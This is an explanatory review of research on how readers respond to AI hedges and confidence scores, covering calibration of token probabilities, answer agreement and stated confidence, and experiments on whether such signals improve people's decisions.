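The group without AI did best overall, probably because its members looked things up. About 93% of their answers drew on their own internet searches, compared with 19% in the group that saw AI answers without hedges. Hedges led people to search somewhat more often. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people did their own searches for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

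First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. Their intention to use it averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that wants to keep its users has a reason to choose impersonal wording, even though only first-person wording significantly improved accuracy.

People also disagreed about why the system hedged. Just over half of those who saw hedges thought it could not answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected it was avoiding liability, or that its makers had restricted what it could say about medicine. Readers who think a hedge is legal boilerplate have little reason to check the answer.

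### Moderate hedging

In an experiment published in 2025, Xu, Song and Lee tested how strongly an AI system should hedge. They had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a system that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest when the system expressed medium uncertainty, regardless of how accurate it was.

This supports a moderate tone, but it doesn't show that the hedges were informative. If medium hedging had worked because people learned from it how reliable the system was, the best level of hedging should have changed with the system's accuracy. The researchers recommend improving accuracy first, especially for difficult tasks.

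A small 2026 experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates found no benefit from hedging. The students all answered one reading question, for which the AI recommended a wrong option. Of the 30 who read a hesitant version of its advice, 30% chose the right option, compared with 45% of the 49 who read an assertive version. The difference was not statistically significant. Because the AI never recommended a right option, the experiment couldn't test whether hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

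### What models know and what readers think they know

A model's confidence in its answer helps readers only if its wording conveys that confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information gets lost. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it computed for its answers, which users don't normally see. They then showed 301 people 40 questions each, with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o-mini, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

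People who read the models' ordinary explanations were much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
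| GPT-4o-mini, short answers | 78% | 59% |

Readers' confidence was also less well calibrated than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the answers were right. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this error. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that does better on everyday questions could reasonably have expected more. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' own confidence distinguished them much better on the same questions.

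A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began by saying that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people's confidence rose and fell accordingly. Longer explanations also made people more confident, so they can undo some of the effect of a hedge. The extra text didn't help people judge the answers. Their discrimination was 54% with the long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) and 57% with statements of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

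The researchers suggest that training may be partly responsible for the overconfident explanations, because developers often train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Another possibility is that once a model has committed to an answer, it generates the text that best supports it. The researchers did not test either possibility.

The researchers estimated how readers would respond if the model's hedges matched its confidence. They reused data from the second experiment rather than running a new one, keeping only the responses where the wording happened to fit, such as "not sure" on an answer in which the model had little confidence. For these responses, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than it had with the ordinary explanations.

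Yet people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants could recognise a doubtful answer but knew too little about the subjects to improve on it. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The participants in the medical experiment could search the internet, which may be why even random hedges helped them. Comparing the two experiments suggests that a hedge improves decisions only if the reader can check the answer, for example by looking it up or asking an expert. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and neither varied whether people could check. An assistant could make hedges more useful by telling readers how to check, as in "I'm not sure about the dose, which should be on the packet".

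The models in both experiments are now old: GPT-3.5 is from 2022, PaLM 2 and the Copilot answers are from 2023, and GPT-4o-mini is from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so readers' confidence in their answers is more often justified. Misplaced hedges are also more harmful, because more of them fall on correct answers.

### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports the most direct test of where a hedge should go. It used recorded games in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI system, GPT-4.1, had to find it among 24 similar ones and place it. The person couldn't see the board. If the person asked for "the pink piece" and several were pink, the system might choose the wrong one and report only that it had placed the pink piece.

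In the study, 210 people in the UK read these exchanges from the point of view of the person giving instructions. After each move they said whether they would accept it, undo it, ask the system to explain or give a more specific instruction. Only 36% of the moves were right. Five groups saw the same moves with different information:

- the system's original message
- the original message plus a precise description of the piece it had placed
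- the message and description, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves and on none of the right ones
- the message and description, plus a hedge wherever the model's own stated beliefs about the pieces showed high uncertainty
- the original message and a view of the board.

The last column of the table combines the two acceptance rates into the share of moves that people judged correctly, either by accepting a right move or by declining a wrong one.

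| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Moves judged well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| With description and hedges on known errors | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| With description and the model's own hedges | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. When the message hedged on known errors, they could do so about as well as people who could see the board. The share of errors they accepted fell from 78% to 36%, but the hedges account for only half of that fall. The description alone lowered the share to 57%, because people could compare the piece with their instruction. A specific claim that the reader can check may therefore be as useful as an expression of doubt.

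People who saw the model's own hedges judged the moves no better than people who saw only the description, and significantly worse than people who saw hedges on known errors. The model's hedges didn't help because the moves they flagged were wrong only slightly more often than moves overall (69% compared with 64%). When a hedge fell on a correct move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

People may also be more likely to accept a system's unhedged errors when it hedges elsewhere. The group that saw hedges accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the model had not hedged, while the group without hedges accepted 56% of the same moves. This difference is small and could be due to chance, but readers could plausibly take the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

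The model missed errors because it often had high confidence in the wrong piece. When Poelitz and colleagues made instructions vaguer, models became more uncertain, as they should. But when the researchers added similar pieces to the board, errors rose sharply while stated uncertainty barely changed. The model's confidence often shifted from the right piece to a similar one and stayed almost as high. Readers can't detect this kind of mistake from hedges based on that confidence.

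Newer models did not express much doubt either. When given the puzzles as images, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of instructions and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. Every model used general hedges in fewer than 1% of cases. GPT-5's questions were somewhat well placed, since it asked more often on turns where the system in the recorded game had chosen the wrong piece (22%) than on turns where that system had chosen the right one (11%). A question can also be more useful than a hedge, because the person's answer may resolve the doubt.

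The experiment placed hedges on known errors, which shows how much a perfect signal could help, but no real system could produce such hedges because one that knew which moves were wrong could correct them. Another limit is that people judged recordings, so their choices had no consequences. The paper also wrongly reports that hedges did not improve accuracy in the medical experiment, where first-person hedges did.

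### Does constant hedging teach readers to ignore it?

If an assistant hedges every answer, readers can sensibly ignore the hedges. But they may then also ignore a hedge that matters, as can happen with ice or storm warnings after false alarms.

The nearest evidence for AI systems comes from a comparison of languages. Japanese speakers conventionally hedge more than English speakers, and models follow the same pattern. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o examples of answers containing expressions of certainty and uncertainty and asked it to include such expressions in its own answers. GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones.

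The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages paired with English. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, as one would expect if people give less weight to hedges they hear often.

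The difference has other possible explanations. Reliance was also higher in Japanese after confident phrases, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with hedging. A Japanese hedge may also express politeness more than doubt, in which case people were right to discount it. The experiment compared languages people already knew and did not follow anyone as they got used to a system that hedged too much.

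Confident wording was a problem in every language. When GPT-4o used a strong expression of certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese. People relied on such answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues multiply these rates to estimate how often someone would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer:

- English: 0.11 × 0.66 ≈ 7%
- Japanese: 0.15 × 0.79 ≈ 12%

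The estimate assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers, and its two rates come from different sets of questions. It is still useful because it accounts for both a model's wording and how people respond to it. Based on hedge counts alone, Japanese users would have seemed safer.

Placement has the strongest support of these conditions because the puzzle study tested it directly. The claim that readers must also be able to act on the doubt is only an inference from comparing two experiments. Whether constant hedging loses its effect on users of AI systems is still untested, since none of these experiments followed people over weeks of use. In the medical experiment, each person saw only four hedged answers, too few to learn whether a hedge meant an answer was more likely to be wrong. A proper test would give people the same assistant for several weeks, vary how often it hedged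 on right answers, and then count how many people still checked its answer when it hedged on a wrong one.

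## How do people act when an AI system shows a confidence score?

The traveller with the visa questions should check an answer when the chance of an error is above 20%. The traveller can't tell from a hedge whether that chance is 10% or 40%. A confidence score of 90% or 60% would distinguish the two cases, but only if the score matches the actual chance that the answer is right.

### Where the number comes from

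Suppose the traveller asks when visa applications close, and the assistant answers "14 March". Developers have three common ways to give that answer a confidence score.

One way to compute a confidence score for a language model's answer is to use the probabilities the model gave to the words it chose. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. If it answered "14 March" after giving "14" a probability of 0.5 and then "March" 0.98, the whole answer had a probability of 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is √0.49 = 0.7.

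Developers can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers are "14 March", the score is 80%. Or they can ask the model how sure it is, and it may write "90%".

The same answer could therefore get a score of 49%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and none of these is by definition the chance that 14 March is correct. Word probabilities partly reflect phrasing, since the model might equally have written "March 14". Agreement measures only how consistent the model is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the scores are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another. It adds that users mostly rely on what the model writes about its confidence, since word probabilities are useful mainly to people who can see the model's internal figures.

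### Are the scores calibrated?

The probabilities a model assigns to the words in its answer depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models with up to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the prompt before it. When the prompt was only the question, confidence averaged 15% and was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. When they used the prompt that had originally produced the answer, confidence averaged 73% and was too high in all 20.

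The prompt also changed how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% after the original prompt. The figure for the confidence that the models stated in numbers was 70%, so which kind of score looked better depended on the prompt. The prompt clearly reversed the ranking in 8 of the 20 combinations.

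Agreement among repeated answers can be badly misleading on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 to each question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave consistent answers less often but was slightly more accurate.

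GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but Ding found similar overconfidence in an exploratory check of newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7. The smaller Claude models also chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than expected by chance. A traveller who checks the date with a second chatbot may therefore learn less than they think.

Several studies from 2026 measured the confidence that models state in their own answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, such as one asking for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, scored 0.367. A model's Brier score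 also improves when it gets more answers right, although the paper treats the scores as a measure of calibration. Despite sharing the best score, Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) shows that models of similar accuracy can describe their confidence differently. Six models read values from 102 images of charts and tables and gave a confidence score with each answer.

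| Model | Average stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% |

A confidence score of 98% came with 97% accuracy from one model and 84% from Gemini. Someone who checked only the Gemini answers that scored below 80% would have missed some of its errors. Its scores averaged 97.8%, so at most 11% of its answers can have scored that low, but about 16% were wrong.

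GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence in the table matches its accuracy, but this is weak evidence that it is well calibrated. Like Ada's constant 10% chance of rain, giving every answer 98% confidence would produce the same match without separating right answers from wrong ones. Sánchez writes that on a harder test, where models had to find facts in a folder of financial documents, their stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong.

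The same family of models was far too confident about research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, by Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the average probability was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time.

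Part of this gap may come from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates contain random errors, a list of conjectures it rated above 50% will include many it overestimated and leave out those it underestimated. The result therefore doesn't show how overconfident the model would be about problems a mathematician picked.

The probabilities were still useful for choosing what to work on. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the pattern resembles Cleo's rain forecasts, which ranked the days well but gave the wrong probabilities. A mathematician who knew the model's record could start with the highest-rated conjectures and read "75% or more" as roughly one chance in four.

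Calibration depends on the model, the task and the prompt. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* found that the reliability of stated confidence varied strongly with how researchers asked for it, although some prompts produced well-calibrated scores. On problems about filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured average differences between confidence and accuracy of 12 or 13 percentage points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating, however, the difference was under one point, so a reader could safely have relied on that rating alone.

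Developers can reduce these errors by training the model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that cut the average gap from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. To produce the scores behind these figures, the researchers combined two of the methods above. They asked the model each question several times, took the most common answer, and averaged the confidence the model stated when it gave that answer. Even after training, the error on unfamiliar questions was large enough to move many scores across the traveller's 80% threshold.

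### What people take "confidence" to mean

Even a calibrated score can mislead readers who misunderstand what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 more and then ran a large experiment. In the interviews, some people took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its sources. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the same interview.

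These interpretations can lead to very different actions. Suppose an answer contains ten separate claims and a score of 85%. If that is the chance that the whole answer is right, most such answers contain no errors. But if each claim has an 85% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is only

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20%

A reader who thinks the system has verified the answer won't look for errors in either case. As with a 30% chance of rain, a label could prevent the confusion by naming the reference class, as in "of 100 answers with this score, about 85 are entirely correct". Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score represents, but they did not test such a label.

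In the experiment, 5,151 US adults each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw the answer alone. The other groups saw it with sources, a label of high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or both sources and wording that suggested high or low confidence. People rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

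The level of confidence shown had little effect on how accurate people thought the answer was. Among people who saw some sign of confidence, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale, on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Even the people shown low confidence, which for one group was a score of 30%, rated the answer above the middle of the scale on average.

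A high-confidence label made an answer seem slightly more accurate, by about as much as being right did. Right answers averaged 3.77 for perceived accuracy, and wrong ones averaged 3.62. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness, so the labels couldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

Trust was slightly lower (by 0.13 standard deviations) with percentages than with high and low labels, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Neither format differed significantly from showing no indicator.

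Once people knew whether the answer was right, the differences between the indicators disappeared. A reader who already knows the truth doesn't need a confidence score, so this result doesn't count against showing one. Trust fell by 1.42 points when the answer proved wrong and rose by only 0.45 when it proved right. It also tended to fall further after a confident error, and Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should therefore lean towards low scores. That might protect a chatbot's reputation, but it would worsen calibration and lead users to spend time checking answers that didn't need it.

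All these results concern people's impressions. Participants in the experiment didn't have to act on an answer, such as by watering a plant or taking a drug. Each person saw only one answer, so they couldn't compare a high score with a low one. The survey gives another reason to doubt that scores already guide many decisions. Asking a chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways people checked its answers, well behind searching online or reading the sources.

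### Scores for answers, steps and words

A single score can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed scores help. They gave 192 Americans, nearly all with a university degree, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, four of which were wrong. People could click links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

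One group saw no scores. A second saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red according to their probabilities.

| Scores shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Right answers |
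|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

No format significantly changed how often people were right. Shading the uncertain words did make people agree with the AI more often, though one might expect the opposite. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people about particular parts of the text, perhaps because so much of it was unshaded. That reassurance would be misplaced, since a model can assign a high probability to every word in a false sentence. It can also split the probability between two words that would both be correct.

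The shading made people agree more often with right and wrong answers alike, which explains why it didn't improve accuracy. When half of an AI system's answers are wrong, agreeing with it more often gains as many right answers as it loses. If the system had been right 90% of the time, the same shading would probably have raised accuracy, but people would still have accepted more of the errors.

Showing a score for each step made people less likely to check outside sources. An estimated 32% of people who saw the scores clicked on a link, compared with 56% of those who didn't, and 25% searched the web, compared with 34%. People seem to have examined the diagram instead. Its scores came from the same model that wrote the answer, so the diagram may be a less reliable check than an outside source.

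The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because each format also used a different scoring method and a different picture. The step-by-step diagram also added arguments to the display, and people may have checked less because they had more to read. The researchers defend the design as realistic, since each level of detail calls for its own method. They also deliberately left the scores uncalibrated, as users would find them, so better-calibrated scores might have produced better results.

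### Do people decide better with a score?

Before chatbots, researchers mostly studied classifiers, AI systems that choose from a fixed set of labels. Villavicencio and colleagues cite experiments by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) and Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) as evidence that showing uncertainty can make people think more analytically and rely less on wrong predictions. They also cite Bansal and colleagues (2021) for the finding that explanations of an AI system's answer can fail to reduce overreliance or even increase it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), a more recent review, describes the evidence on showing uncertainty as mixed. It includes a 2022 experiment in which confidence percentages had little effect on people who also knew the system's overall accuracy.

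Markus and colleagues then measured decisions directly by asking 104 people, many of them psychology students, to answer emails from customers of a company selling Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, an AI system ranked eight ready-made replies. Half the participants saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the others saw a green, yellow or red traffic light. For two of the emails, the system's first choice was wrong and the right reply was ranked second.

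| Scores of the top two replies | Traffic lights | Right with decimals | Right with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

For one of these emails, the red light may have discouraged people from choosing the right reply. For the other, both replies had yellow lights, so people had to read them to choose, while scores of 0.57 and 0.43 seemed to show which was better. Traffic lights can help or harm because they hide some differences between scores and exaggerate others, depending on where the designer sets the boundaries between colors. Two emails are too few to show which format is better overall. The experiment also can't show whether scores improved decisions, because everyone saw some kind of score.

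People may use confidence scores better once they have experience with a particular system. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI system's claim about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that claim. Each person judged 50 times whether the system would count as right, and learned the result after each attempt. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only clue.

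| The system's confidence | Judged correctly, first 10 attempts | Judged correctly, last 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the experiment, people had learned to correct the scores of a consistently overconfident or underconfident system, and they used it as effectively as the standard one. But 44% of the people who saw reversed scores never learned to use them well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

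This kind of learning is much harder with real chatbots. The scores in the experiment separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect judge would have been correct 97% of the time, far more often than the scores in the studies of real models would allow. Chatbot users also seldom find out immediately whether an answer was right, and the same model may be overconfident about mathematics and underconfident about charts. The experiment measured only whether people could judge the system, since participants had no knowledge of their own to combine with its answers.

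### Why a calibrated score may not help

Suppose an insurance assessor uses an AI system to help decide whether each of 100 claims is genuine. The system gives a confidence of 90% on 60 claims and gets 54 of them right. It gives 60% on the other 40 and gets 24 right. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and an assessor who always followed the system would be right 78 times.

An assessor can follow the system when its score is high and use their own judgement when it is low. Whether this seemingly sensible strategy works depends on which claims the assessor finds difficult. Each assessor below would be right on 75 of the 100 claims if they worked alone.

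| Assessor | Right alone on the 60 high-score claims | Right alone on the 40 low-score claims | Total right when deciding only the low-score claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has different weaknesses from the system | 45 | 30 | 54 + 30 = 84 |
| Finds the same claims hard | 53 | 22 | 54 + 22 = 76 |

An assessor who finds the same claims hard as the system does will make worse decisions by using a calibrated score than by ignoring it and always following the system. The low scores correctly identify the system's doubtful answers, but the assessor has no better answers to replace them with. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were in a similar position.

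The trouble is again the reference class. A score of 60% describes all 40 low-score claims, but the assessor's choice matters only when they disagree with the system. If the assessor with different weaknesses makes errors independently of the system on these claims, the 40 divide as follows:

- both are right on 18
- only the assessor is right on 12
- only the system is right on 6
- both are wrong on 4.

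The assessor and the system disagree on 18 claims, and the system is right on 6 of those, or 33%. The assessor should therefore overrule it when they disagree, even though its 60% score is correctly calibrated. For the other assessor, the system could easily be right in most disagreements, and the same 60% would be a reason to accept its answer. The two assessors therefore can't both rely on a single score to decide whether to overrule the system.

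An assessor who knows more than the system about some claims may also overrule it on the wrong ones. Suppose the assessor who gets 30 of the 40 low-score claims right alone gets 19 of 20 household claims and 11 of 20 motor claims right, while the system gets 12 of each right. The assessor does best by deciding the household claims and following the system on the motor claims, which gives 31 right answers out of 40. But an assessor who wrongly believes they are better at motor claims will do the reverse and get only 23 right, one fewer than the system alone.

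An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that people misjudge when to overrule an AI system. Participants knew that the system had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answer made them much more accurate, but they were still right only 49.8% of the time, so most would probably have done better by always following it. Those who had been surer of their own answers were less likely to switch when the system disagreed, which is reasonable only if people who feel surer are also right more often. Judging by its statistics, the experiment had only about 27 participants.

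One proposed solution is to adjust the system's scores to suit the people who use them. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that people can learn more efficiently how best to combine their judgement with a system's if its confidence is aligned with their confidence in their own predictions. The result is theoretical and covers predictions with two possible outcomes. An insurer could start more simply by recording who was right each time an assessor and the system disagreed, and showing each assessor the results separately for household and motor claims. The dot experiment gives some reason to think people would learn from such a record.

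A confidence score alone gives little help when neither the person nor the system knows the answer and the person has to look it up. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that picks out the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them by how much they are worth checking, and suggests what to do about each. In a trial, 18 people had time to check only part of an answer. They checked more efficiently and found the work less demanding with the tool than with confidence cues alone.
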